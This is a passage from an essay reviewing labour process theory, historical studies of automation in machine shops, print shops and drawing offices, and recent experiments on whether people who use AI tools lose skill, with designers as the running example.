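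It also makes losing the ability to work unaided look less serious, because few people in a modern economy can do a whole job alone. But this is reassuring only if someone on the team can still notice that the reorder button is missing.

Knights and Willmott (2007), in *Socialization, yes. skill upgrading, probably*, agreed with Adler about socialization and thought he was probably right about skill upgrading, but denied that he had a robust theory of the labour process. Thompson, a leading British theorist of the labour process, rejects the idea of a built-in tendency toward either deskilling or upgrading. He argues that employers are under pressure to make labour cheaper, but that this leads to deskilling only in some conditions. In others, a firm may move into a new line of business, hire more skilled people and profit from innovation.

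Thompson is also less hopeful than Adler about what workers get in return. He argues that employers have spent decades trying to tap workers' tacit knowledge through teamwork and knowledge management, while offering them more pressure and less security. This fits the prediction that knowledge will pass from workers to employers better than it fits the other predictions. A firm that wants to use its designers' tacit skill has a reason to keep them skilled, at least until it can record what they know.

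### A theory without a law of deskilling

In 1977 the British Marxists of the Brighton Labour Process Group named deskilling as one of three laws built into capitalist work, along with hierarchy and the division between intellectual and manual labour. Thompson considers these laws inaccurate and confused. He points out that the line between planning and doing moves, and that calling it inherent does not help explain why it moves.

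In 1990 he proposed a replacement, known as the *core theory*, which he and his frequent co-author Chris Smith went on to defend. Thompson (2009), in *Labour Process Theory and Critical Management Studies*, explains that he wanted to separate strong tendencies in capitalism from particular outcomes such as deskilling and Taylorism. Qin and Cheon set out its four principles:

- Work produces the surplus from which employers profit, so it deserves special attention.
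- Competition forces employers to keep changing how people work.
- Employers need some system of control, because buying labour power does not guarantee work.
- Workers and employers have conflicting interests, but employers also need workers' cooperation, so workers may resist, put up with things or consent.

The list does not include the word "skill". Competitive pressure can lead one employer to split a design job and another to enlarge it, so the theory is consistent with either result. This makes it harder to refute than Braverman's, but less informative. Adler complained that such a view was easy to reconcile with unclear data but could not explain a century of rising skill.

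For designers, the core theory is most useful for showing when deskilling is likely. An agency that sells cheap websites to small shops competes on price, so it has a strong incentive to split the work and hire cheaper workers. A company whose customers choose it for its design may do better with fewer, more skilled people. The predictions about split jobs, training and lost ability could therefore hold at the agency but not at the company. Conflict over pay and over who owns the knowledge should arise at both.

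Fifty years after Braverman's book, his successors disagree about how much of his approach to keep. *Labour process theory* (2024) describes the field as the equivalent of a normal science, with settled principles and flexible categories for control and labour power. *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2024) concludes that there is "only a route forward from, rather than back to Braverman". In the 2026 anniversary issue, Anderson and colleagues reject the neutrality of the normal-science approach and want research that helps workers change their conditions. Woodcock and colleagues call the move towards normal science a second retreat from Marxism. Much of this disagreement is political, and better data on skill would not settle it.

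Two other papers in the issue cover work closer to design. Anderson and colleagues summarise a study by Anna Zoellner and Angus Dixon of factual television in Britain, where producers used to control a programme from idea to finished film. The producers now describe a "sausage factory" in which they have less autonomy and managers have more control. Braverman's argument predicts this shift of control to managers, and the study reports it in a creative trade, though the evidence is workers' own accounts.

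Satomi Mikamoto examines what happens when AI software takes over production planning in Japanese food manufacturing. Braverman expected managers to take over the planning that workers lost, but in this case managers could lose it too. Something similar may already be happening to designers, who used AI more while working out what to make than while finishing it in Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami's survey. If that continues, fewer people may decide what to make, even at firms where managers haven't taken those decisions away from designers.

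## What happened to skill in machine shops, print shops and drawing offices

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, computers took over part of the work of machinists, newspaper compositors and draughtsmen. All three trades combined judgement with manual work, and researchers could still interview people who remembered the old methods. Draughtsmen are the closest precedent for designers who use AI. Machinists matter because Braverman used numerical control as his main example of machinery that takes planning away from workers.

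### Who programs the machine tool

In *Social choice in machine design*, the historian David Noble (1979) asks why only one of two methods for automating machine tools caught on after the Second World War. General Electric and a few smaller firms developed one of them, *record-playback*, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part himself while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, which preserved his skill and allowed the machine to produce identical parts when the tape was played back. The engineers behind the other method, numerical control, hoped to do without that skill. Office staff described the part mathematically from the engineering drawing, worked out the path of the cutting tool, and broke that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

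Manufacturers had technical and financial reasons to prefer numerical control. The US Air Force wanted aircraft parts too complex for record-playback, and it spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. But engineers who had worked on both systems at General Electric also talked to Noble about control. One potential customer had reacted to a demonstration of record-playback with "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." In Connecticut, two shop managers told Noble that operators could not learn to program. After he answered each of their arguments, they admitted that they did not want operators to program. This is good evidence that managers wanted control, but it can't show how much that mattered, because the subsidy and the technical requirements pushed firms in the same direction.

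Managers did not get all the control they wanted. Tools wore down, castings varied, programs contained mistakes, and a crash could wreck very expensive equipment, so somebody at the machine had to know how to cut metal. Noble found that many firms first put unskilled people on the machines, then saw their error and upgraded the job. Operators also turned the cutting speed down to 70% or 80% of the programmed rate, and some managers responded by programming it at 130%. Noble thought Braverman had wrongly inferred what happened on the shop floor from what managers intended.

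Noble's best comparison is between two plants with newer machines whose programs operators could edit on the spot. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not let operators do this and often locked the controls. A state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, had about as many workers, made similar products and used the same types of machine. Its operators learned programming and routinely rewrote programs to suit themselves, and a programmer then approved the corrected tape for storage. Their union had hired its own computing researchers and won the right to take part in decisions about technology. The difference between the two plants cannot be due to the machines, though Norway and Massachusetts differ in many ways besides their unions.

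British machinists also kept much of their skill. Scott explains in *Craft skills in flexible manufacturing systems* (1987) that programs written in an office usually needed correcting at the machine, and that an experienced operator could hear when a cut was going wrong. Bryn Jones observed in *Destruction or redistribution of engineering skills* (1982) that firms were often as bad as ever at getting the right tools to the right place on time. Scott adds that managers then relied on machinists' initiative to keep production going. Skill mattered most where jobs kept changing. After a machinist corrected a program on its first run, later runs often needed less skill, and Scott accepts that numerical control tended to deskill workers who made large batches. A designer who generates a new kind of screen every week may likewise have more use for her skill than one who generates banners from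 a template.

Surveys give a better idea of how common each arrangement was. *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation* (Kelley, 1989) found that American plants fitted neither strict Taylorism nor full control by workers, because office staff and machinists often shared the programming. Kelley also surveyed production managers at a random sample of plants in 21 industries in 1986–87. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) reports that the technology and the product market did not by themselves determine whether machinists programmed. Small plants belonging to small firms tended to give machinists the most opportunity to program, as one would expect if dividing work is profitable only at a certain scale.

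Burnes (1988) followed nine engineering companies for three years and concluded, in *New technology and job design*, that managers' values and competence, along with each firm's existing practices, shaped jobs more than the technology did. Kelley found that plants used programmable machines most efficiently where production workers did more of the programming. Some employers may therefore have given up output to keep control, although Kelley's finding could also reflect a greater willingness to trust workers in well-run plants.

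### London's newspaper compositors

For *Brothers*, Cockburn interviewed compositors at four newspaper companies in London as they moved from metal type to computerised typesetting. Linotype operators had used a special keyboard to cast each line in metal, and other compositors had fitted the metal into pages, reading it upside down. Under the new system, they typed on an ordinary keyboard and pasted strips of photographic paper onto a page.

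Linotype operators could still work their old keyboards as fast as ever after newspapers stopped needing them to, whereas a designer who delegates drawing to AI may forget how to draw. The operators also didn't need to cast metal to check a printed page for mistakes. If designers need practice at drawing to notice what is wrong with a generated screen, those who stop drawing may lose that ability too.

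The compositors' pay did not fall as soon as their work became easier to learn, because their union bargained to keep the new keyboards for its members. Even in 1985, their pay did not show how replaceable they had become. The protection lasted only as long as the union's power. In January 1986, Rupert Murdoch's company moved its national newspapers to a new plant at Wapping in east London, dismissed more than 5,000 striking print workers and brought out the papers without them.

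### Cooley's case against dividing design in two

Promoters of computer-aided design (CAD) proposed an attractive division of labor in which the computer would do the routine part of design and leave the creative part to the designer. They argued that computers are faster and more consistent than people but lack their creativity.

In *Human Centred Systems*, Mike Cooley (1987) argues that this bargain is itself Taylorist, because it separates hand from brain in design as Taylor did in manual work. Designers build up quantitative information about a problem, review it and then make a judgement. Cooley says that even if we could list the routine tasks, we could not state in advance when during them the judgement has to come. For example, a draughtsman working out the dimensions of a bracket might notice that nobody will be able to reach one of the bolts with a spanner. If a computer works out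 the dimensions, he gets a correct drawing but may never notice the problem.

This resembles Schön's account of drawing, except that Cooley applied it to dull calculations as well as sketches. The argument implies that anyone who wants to automate a task is responsible for finding out what designers notice while they do it. It doesn't prove that every routine task matters, since a draughtsman probably learns little from lettering his fortieth title block.

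Cooley also thought CAD would exhaust people. He reported that in some kinds of mechanical design it forced up the rate of decision-making by about 1,900%, and he cited experiments in which an engineer's efficiency at a screen fell by 30–40% in the first hour and 70–80% in the second. If such declines had been typical, CAD would have been almost useless after two hours. But his underlying worry is reasonable, because a machine that produces alternatives faster than a designer can judge them may leave her with more decisions and less time for each.

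Cooley's best-known example is HARNESS, a system for designing buildings. It treated a building as a communication route, and the computer stored ready-made architectural elements. The architect could arrange these along the route but could not change them or add new ones. Cooley compared this to playing with a sophisticated Lego set. Architects from a local authority told a British Computer Society meeting that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years found it extremely hard to get ordinary architectural work, because employers assumed they had lost their skill.

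Cooley repeated this anecdote second-hand and didn't say how many architects it concerned. Nobody tested whether they had become worse at designing. Employers may have assumed so because of the kind of buildings the architects had worked on. The anecdote still suggests how a tool could harm a designer's career before it harmed her ability, since employers often have only her past projects to judge her by.

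Cooley did not want designers to give up computers. He took his alternative from the control engineer Howard Rosenbrock, who saw two ways to build a design tool. One is to break the work into steps and store experienced designers' knowledge in the program, so that someone with less training can do the job by making a series of simple choices. Braverman's example of an engineer who fills in a form to design an electric motor fits this description well.

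Rosenbrock's program for designing control systems, such as those that keep a machine running at a steady speed, instead left the design decisions to the engineer. She proposed a design, and the program did a great deal of calculation to show how stable it would be, how fast it would respond and how sensitive it would be to disturbances. If she did not like the result, she could also use the displays to see how she might improve it.

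For the pharmacy screen, a tool like Rosenbrock's might show the designer how her layout looked to a patient with twelve medicines or one whose prescription had expired. She would then change the layout herself. The tool could save her hours of tedious checking and still give her practice in judging layouts. Rosenbrock's program shows that such tools are possible. Cooley reported that large companies and funding bodies had little enthusiasm for a similar approach to programming lathes, and he blamed politics rather than technical problems.

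### What researchers found in drawing offices

Several sociologists went into drawing offices in the 1980s to see whether Cooley was right. Kennedy reviews their work in *Design Practice* (2002), a University of Glasgow thesis. Baldry and Connolly's 1986 study came closest to supporting Cooley. It found little evidence that draughtsmen had lost skill, but it found that their work had become more fragmented. Firms put the CAD equipment in separate, often dark, rooms, which broke up the social life of the office. They also brought in shifts to keep the expensive machines busy, and all the companies Baldry and Connolly visited thought shift work was inevitable.

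Other researchers found exceptions to this pattern. McLoughlin saw one firm put its CAD machines in the main drawing office, and Löwstedt found no shift work in Sweden. McLoughlin concluded that CAD changed the skills needed to draw, but that draughtsmen needed much the same engineering knowledge as before. He also found that they often understood the new systems better than their supervisors did. Until the supervisors caught up, this was the opposite of what happened when Taylor collected his machinists' knowledge.

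Kennedy used these studies to reject the deskilling thesis. He accused Cooley of overstating the power of the technology, and argued that managers were more bewildered by CAD than determined to use it against their staff. The second argument does less to refute the thesis than he thought, because people can lose skill without anyone intending it. He is more persuasive when he says that sociologists mistook drawings for the whole product of design. Someone who stops drawing by hand may still work out how a part should fit, how it might fail and how it should be made.

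Kennedy's own evidence came from 17 interviews with 28 people in Britain and Australia, and he sought out older designers who could describe how their work had changed. They generally welcomed new tools and adapted them to their own purposes. He was an engineer himself, which probably helped them talk freely. But he interviewed practising designers, so a draughtsman who had lost his job to CAD and left the trade was unlikely to be included.

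*The Coming of CAD and the Changing Culture of the Architect's Practice* (O'Connell and Spencer, 1991) shows more clearly how CAD could change the order in which architects thought through a design. It draws on interviews with 27 people at a bank, a commercial practice and a city council's housing department, all of which used the same system, GABLE. Twenty of the 27 said they now had to specify measurements earlier. A bank architect said he used to start drawing straight away and try to understand the building as he went along, but now he had to understand it before he began.

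That sounds like a loss of the loop that Schön described. Yet few of the architects felt they were designing with the computer. They sketched by hand until they had largely settled the design, then moved to the screen. Very few thought CAD was deskilling. So the architects, with whom designers usually compare themselves, had given up hand drafting but kept sketching. An AI tool that produces a finished mock-up from a paragraph of text can replace the sketch as well, so the architects' experience may not reassure designers who use one.

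The same software also had different effects at different organisations. Architects at the commercial practice, which was under constant financial pressure, talked about finishing jobs faster and doing more work with fewer people. Those at the city council talked about trying more options, and they invited tenants in to experiment with colour schemes. O'Connell and Spencer recorded what the architects believed, but did not compare the architects' buildings or test their drawing.

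Manske and Wolf (1989) found in *Design work in change* that the effects also varied among mechanical engineering companies in West Germany, depending largely on whether a firm made one-off machines, standard ones or something in between. Skilled design jobs kept their level of skill. Some jobs that had already lost most of their skill disappeared, and new jobs appeared for specialists who developed and supported CAD. The average skill of a design office could therefore rise while the people doing its simplest work lost their jobs.

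An American aircraft manufacturer offers better support for Braverman. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) sent researchers there in the early 1980s. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* reports that CAD removed routine work, reduced errors and let engineers try more alternatives. The company also wanted to make decisions as early as possible in an aircraft's design and then pass the data to later stages. OTA expected jobs at the start of the process to become broader and more challenging, while engineers at later stages would have proportionately less creative work. This is close to the prediction that fewer people will decide what to make. CAD did not require this division, which followed from the company's plan for its data.

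In consulting engineering, by contrast, two jobs merged. An engineer used to mark up a paper plan by hand, a drafter redrew it to a proper standard, and they passed it back and forth until it was finished. *The Catch-Up Game* (Walther, 2007) describes how software firms then added design functions to drafting programs. Drafters took on design tasks, and engineers began to produce their own drawings. Later programs let a designer build a three-dimensional model and extract the drawings from it, which greatly reduced the need for a full-time drafter. Walther, a consulting engineer, was writing from experience and had no figures. He expected the drafter's traditional role to disappear eventually and thought the trend would show within five or ten years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted well over 100,000 drafters in 2023.

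The merger of drafting and design is evidence against the prediction that employers will split design jobs, since the remaining designers did more of the whole job than before. Drafters who learned to design gained skill, but employers no longer needed those who could only draw. Newcomers also lost a job in which they could learn by redrawing other people's designs. Giordano (1992) had suggested in *Automation and the Design Process* that drafting and design might see the most far-reaching changes in automated work.

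CAD also helped some people who could not draw well. *CAD and creativity* (Lawson, 2002) describes an architecture student whose work was dull and whose marks were too low for the next stage of his training. He spent a year at a firm that used CAD, returned with excellent designs and later won a prize. Lawson concluded that the student had a good spatial imagination but had been designing only shapes he could draw. In an experiment by Robert Aish, nursery teachers used a simple CAD system to design a nursery, and a panel of other nursery teachers preferred their designs to those of architects. This is some evidence against the idea that good design requires drawing skill, although the panel judged what teachers want from a nursery and not whether the building was technically sound.

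Lawson worried more about the students he examined at half a dozen universities, who kept showing him impressive computer presentations of poor buildings. He thought this had been rare before CAD, because people who drew well usually designed well too. He admitted that his evidence was largely anecdotal. If he was right, examiners could no longer rely on poor drawing to warn them of a weak design.

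### Skill across whole economies

National statistics include workers whom a study of one office would miss. Adler drew partly on Kenneth Spenner's 1988 review to argue that skill had risen. But only one of the studies of technology and skill in that review, by Eva Mueller and her colleagues in 1969, measured technology. Their sample covered 2,662 jobs, but only 228 involved a worker who had stayed in the same job for five years and seen a change of machine. The long-run statistics therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether skill rose or fell, but little about how machines affected it.

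In the UK skills surveys, workers reported the qualifications and training their jobs required. Both requirements rose between 1986 and 2006, which counts against the prediction that entry requirements would fall. But as Thompson noted, workers lost discretion over their tasks during part of that period, even though their jobs required more skill.

Kunst (2019), however, found in *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* that these workers had been losing skill since the 1950s, based on data on pay and employment by occupation from more than 150 countries. His evidence relies on wages, which also reflect bargaining power and, as the feminist critics pointed out, who does the work. Still, his finding can explain how both sides of the old argument found support. An economy can need more educated people overall while factories offer fewer jobs in which someone with little schooling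 can learn a valuable skill.

Boustan and her co-authors (2022) compared American industries by their exposure to computerised numerical control, which spread from the 1970s. They found that total employment rose in the more exposed industries, where college-educated workers gained jobs and less-educated workers lost them. Workers in those industries also returned to education. Many designers have degrees and would have gained from that change, but a degree may not protect them from AI, which can do work that graduates do.

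### How the choice of case changes the verdict

In 1984 B. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems, objected in The New York Review of Books that aerospace, the industry Noble had studied, was not typical. He said that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in small job shops, which take on short runs of varied work. He had never seen a shop adopt the machines successfully without an experienced machinist in charge, and he thought such machinists gained skill by planning the whole process. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with a 1983 industry count in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines. Kuttner had a commercial interest in the technology and may have overstated the number in small shops. Neither man's figures disprove Noble's account of aerospace or Kuttner's account of the shops he knew.

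Not all small shops resembled Kuttner's. OTA visited seven, with 10 to 200 employees, and found that their owners had generally centralised control and reduced the skill that machining required. The most skilled machinists disliked the new machines unless they had become involved in programming. Kelley's much larger survey found that small plants were the most likely to give machinists the chance to program. Both findings can be true, since small shops could offer programming work more often than large factories and still leave many machinists without it. OTA had picked leading users of automation and spent one day at each shop, so Attewell's warning about case studies applies to its findings.

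A single case can still refute a claim that something is impossible. Machine operators at Kongsberg edited programs, which disproves the claim that operators cannot do so, although specialist programmers there still wrote most of the programs for complex aircraft parts. Rosenbrock's program showed that a powerful design tool need not make the designer's choices for her.

Researchers also have to decide whom to follow. Someone who studied a consulting engineer's office only after drafting and design had merged would have met skilled designers doing varied work, but not the drafters who had left. A study of designers and AI could likewise miss those who had left if it began with the people who still had design jobs.

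## Experiments on what people can do unaided after using AI

Nobody tested whether the architects in Cooley's anecdote had lost skill. Researchers have since run such tests on people who use AI, mostly students and programmers and rarely designers.

### Why good work done with AI says little about learning

A junior at the pharmacy chain who makes excellent screens with an AI tool may have learned a great deal about layout or almost nothing, and the screens could look the same either way. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, how well someone does a task at the time, from *learning*, a lasting change in what that person can do later and in new conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) applies this distinction to AI and notes that either can change without the other. Practice often teaches people more when it feels harder, because they have to remember things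 and correct their own mistakes, so a tool that makes the work easier may also reduce how much they learn.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from an online learning platform to compare mathematics problems that AI can easily solve with problems it cannot, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Students' recall of the AI-solvable material declined in supervised tests, but their odds of a correct answer on it in unsupervised tests rose by 85%, most likely because they were using AI during the test. A teacher who saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought the students were learning more.

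An experiment can avoid this problem. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, so any initial difference in ability or motivation between the groups is due to chance. Later they take the tool away and give everyone the same test. If the pharmacy chain instead compared juniors who liked prompting with juniors who liked drawing, it could not tell whether the tool had caused any difference in their results.

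### Trials in which AI users did worse

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with about a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey who were practising mathematics. As Fan reports, pupils with a tutor based on OpenAI's GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Pupils who used a version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

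Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to write two small features with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. Some had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. In a quiz straight afterwards, the developers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of the group without AI, though other papers often cite it as a 17% drop. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance.

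The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, according to Anthropic, which published the study although it sells such assistants. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. If the same is true of designers, the juniors who delegate most will be weakest at finding errors, which they must do to oversee AI's work.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 American adults in total. Participants solved fraction problems in two trials and answered questions about short texts in the third. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning for the last three problems. In all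 three trials, people who had used AI solved fewer of those three problems than people who had worked alone throughout.

Researchers usually express such gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 58th from the bottom. Fan gives the loss in these trials as about 0.42, but that figure is from the reading trial alone. The two fractions trials found losses of 0.45 and 0.20, and the smaller one is more reliable. In the trial that found 0.45, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed people who were weak at fractions and worked alone, but kept equally weak people who had copied answers from the AI. When the researchers used a short test beforehand to decide whom to drop, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points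 to 6.

Liu and colleagues also counted how often people skipped a problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem meant not trying it. In the reading trial, AI users skipped 8% of the final problems and the others skipped 1%. In the better fractions trial, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. The people who worked alone had just practised on eleven or twelve problems, while many AI users had practised on few or none and may have got used to instant answers. The trials therefore measure missed practice and reduced effort better than they measure lost skill. Effort may also matter more in the trials than at work, because participants earned the same however many problems they solved.

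### A trial in which AI users did better

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than those who weren't on an unaided test that day, and 0.21 higher a week later. The essays they wrote without AI a week later also scored 0.24 higher.

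| Unaided test | People | Average of those who had no AI | Difference for those who had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, coding quiz | 52 | 67% | −17 points |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 305 | 74% | −17 points |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with a test beforehand | 585 | 77% | −6 points |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 89% | −13 points |
| Contractor and Reyes, knowledge test the same day | 211 | 56.3% | +7.2 points |
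| Contractor and Reyes, knowledge test a week later | 211 | 50.0% | +3.9 points |

One reason for the difference may be what people did with the time AI saved. Contractor and Reyes's two groups studied for about the same amount of time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. They also knew that their pay depended on how well they did. The pharmacy designer might likewise learn more if she used a saved hour to watch patients trying to reorder, and would probably learn less if her manager had her spend it generating another screen.

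The tests also measured different things. Contractor and Reyes mostly tested students' knowledge and understanding, and a chatbot can explain a subject well. Liu and colleagues asked people to carry out a procedure, which people learn largely by practice. Drawing and layout seem closer to the procedure, though a designer also needs facts about patients, materials or building codes that an AI could teach her.

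When people use AI may also matter. A trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota compared using AI from the start with using it only for the final edit, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early did better later, even without it. Both groups used AI, so the trial provides more evidence on when to use it than on whether to use it.

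### Does it depend on who does the thinking?

Many of these results fit the rule that people learn less when AI does their thinking for them and may learn more when it helps them think. In the Turkish trial, hints avoided the loss that solutions caused. Contractor and Reyes's students mostly asked AI to explain things. Those who had it write their essays got better marks at first, but the advantage was gone a week later. In the better fractions trial, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%.

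Fan also describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. They wrote the replies themselves, and an AI system assessed them and suggested improvements. Their skill rose by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large gain. Rosenbrock's design program divided the work in much the same way.

But in most of these trials, people chose how to use AI, so differences between groups of users may come from the people rather than from how they used the tool. Some of these groups were also small. Contractor and Reyes could classify only 9% of their AI users, probably fewer than ten students, as leaving the work to AI. Shen and Tamkin sorted their AI users into six patterns, and the group with the highest average score, 86%, had only two people.

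In the better fractions trial, people who had access to AI but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had access. Those who didn't use AI can hardly have learned from it, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. By the same reasoning, some people who asked AI for answers might have done badly anyway. The groups scored about equally on a test beforehand, but its three easy problems could have missed such differences.

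The same difficulty arises in a trial reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), which analysed results from 124 adults who solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order. Some worked alone, while others could give up points to have a simulated AI reveal where an object belonged. In a final round without help, people who had used the AI placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But 33 of the 75 people who had not used the AI had been free to do so, and they may already have been better at puzzles.

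Wu and colleagues' randomly assigned groups give a fairer comparison. All three were about equally accurate in the final round, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked alone and 87 for those offered expensive help. Cheap help may therefore have slowed people down later. Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent more of their time working alone, whereas the number of times they asked for help made no difference. That fits the rule, but people had again chosen how long to work alone.

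Researchers can control which tool pupils use more easily than how much pupils think. Fan points out that one pupil may follow hints mechanically, while another who gets a full answer may check every step. The Turkish trial shows that an AI tutor that gave hints did less harm than one that gave solutions, but it doesn't show that the hints worked by making pupils think.

Other trials fit the rule badly. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, gave 640 people puzzles in which they had to find a word that links three others, as "book" links "shelf", "log" and "worm". Some saw the AI's answer, some got coaching that suggested associated words without giving the answer, and some had no help. When everyone later worked unaided, the coached group was 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the group that had had no help. They had practised on only three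 puzzles, which may have been too few to learn the method. Fan cites a trial of 329 students in which direct advice led to more revision than questions meant to make them reflect. A tool that withholds answers can leave a beginner stuck, so a junior designer might learn little from one that only asked whether her screen was clear.

### Why beginners gain most, and why that is not lost skill

While people are using AI, it often helps beginners the most, an effect called *levelling*. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more problems per hour with an AI assistant, while the most skilled gained little. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) describes that study and interprets levelling as deskilling of the job.

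An earlier version, *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, sets out a model of when this happens. A user writes a prompt, evaluates the result, and accepts it, edits it or tries again. Expertise can help at each step. An expert has few chances to do better than a novice if someone else has written the prompt and the result is easy to judge and needs little editing. If prompting, evaluating or editing takes judgement, AI may instead widen the gap between them, which Crowston and Bolici call a *multiplier effect*. AI may also leave the value of expertise unchanged.

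One study in their review tested work close to interface design. Campero and co-workers asked 200 programmers to reproduce a web page in code, half of them with help from OpenAI's GPT-3. They then gave the same tool to 50 people who could not program, and 95% of them finished in about the same time as the professionals. This supports the prediction that knowledge will pass from workers to systems that other people own. But the participants were copying an existing design, so they could check their work against the original. A novice designing the pharmacy's reorder screen would have no original to check for missing buttons.

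When an AI system suggested billing codes to people who code medical records, the most experienced workers gained the most speed because they could judge the suggestions faster. By this logic, AI should narrow the gap between novice and experienced designers most on work that anyone can check at a glance, such as resizing a banner. Experienced designers should keep more of their advantage on work where faults are hard to see.

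In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss. Among people working without AI, the more educated outperformed the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations. Among those using AI, the gap was 0.139. This narrower gap describes what people achieve with the tool, so it cannot show that anyone has lost skill. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI, and those who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't. The less educated AI users did slightly better than less educated people who had worked without it, though they still trailed the more educated AI users by 0.200 standard deviations.

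The follow-up questions were about the problem people had just worked on, so they tested how well people understood it, not whether they had become better at solving business problems in general. The result still shows that levelling can occur without any immediate loss of skill. AI could therefore weaken an experienced designer's bargaining power without making her worse at drawing.

### Experiments with designers

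Most experiments on design measure what people produce while using AI. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, looked for *design fixation*, the tendency to repeat features of an example one has seen. They recruited 60 people with some experience of visual design, mostly students, and asked them to sketch as many characters for a chatbot as they could in 20 minutes. Everyone saw the same example character. A third had no other source of inspiration, a third could search Google Images, and a third could generate pictures with Midjourney.

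The example had 14 distinctive features. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about three of them when people had no pictures to consult, and nearly five when they used either Midjourney or Google. Most of the increase in copying therefore seems to come from consulting pictures, with AI adding little or nothing. Midjourney users also produced slightly less original ideas. The average sketch made without pictures was of a type that 86% of the other participants had not drawn, compared with about 83% for sketches made with Midjourney. Some participants stopped copying the example and became fixated on Midjourney's pictures instead.

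Fixation can have benefits. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises research on design contests, which found that entrants who could see the leading designs produced better work on average but less original work. Patients might prefer a pharmacy screen that looks like others they have used, but a designer fixated on those screens would be less likely to think of arranging the medicines by the date they run out.

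Fixation also makes it hard to judge a designer by what she makes with AI. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) raises this problem for studies in which ordinary people design health apps with a generative system, because researchers may mistake features the system supplied for the participants' own ideas. An employer reading a portfolio of AI-assisted screens may likewise credit the designer with the system's ideas.

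Comparing finished designs does not show how AI tools affect the people who use them. In *Usable but Conventional*, Romero, Wiese and colleagues (2026) had 92 computing students rate ten interface prototypes. The students did not know that AI tools had made five of them and a researcher experienced in interface design had made the others. On a scale from −3 to 3, the AI prototypes averaged 0.43 and the human ones 0.37. The paper concludes that AI tends to reinforce conventional patterns, but its ratings hardly support that, since the students found the human designs slightly more conventional.

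Some experiments have tested originality after people stopped using AI, though not with designers. In another trial, Kumar and colleagues asked 460 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Those who had earlier seen the AI's ideas were about as original on their own as those who had seen nothing. Those who had seen its *strategies* for finding ideas were less original, and their ideas resembled one another more. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 college students for longer. ChatGPT improved the students' creative work over five days, but their performance returned to its starting level when they worked without it, both on the seventh day and about a month later. Their ideas also became more alike and remained so after they stopped using ChatGPT.

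This suggests that a team might consider fewer kinds of screen even if every designer in it remained as inventive as before. A test of each designer's ability could miss this loss.

Evidence on the quality of critique is weaker still. Huang and Poon (2026), in *SuperSkillsStack*, read accounts from 80 teams of design students about how they had used AI. Teams that had visited a site or interviewed its users described catching errors in AI suggestions because of what they had seen there. Such visits and interviews could plausibly help designers stay able to check AI's work without drawing everything themselves. But the students were describing their own judgement in coursework, and nobody tested how many faults they could find in faulty designs.

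No known experiment has had designers work with AI for months and then draw, lay out or criticise a design without it.

### Short trials, mostly of learners

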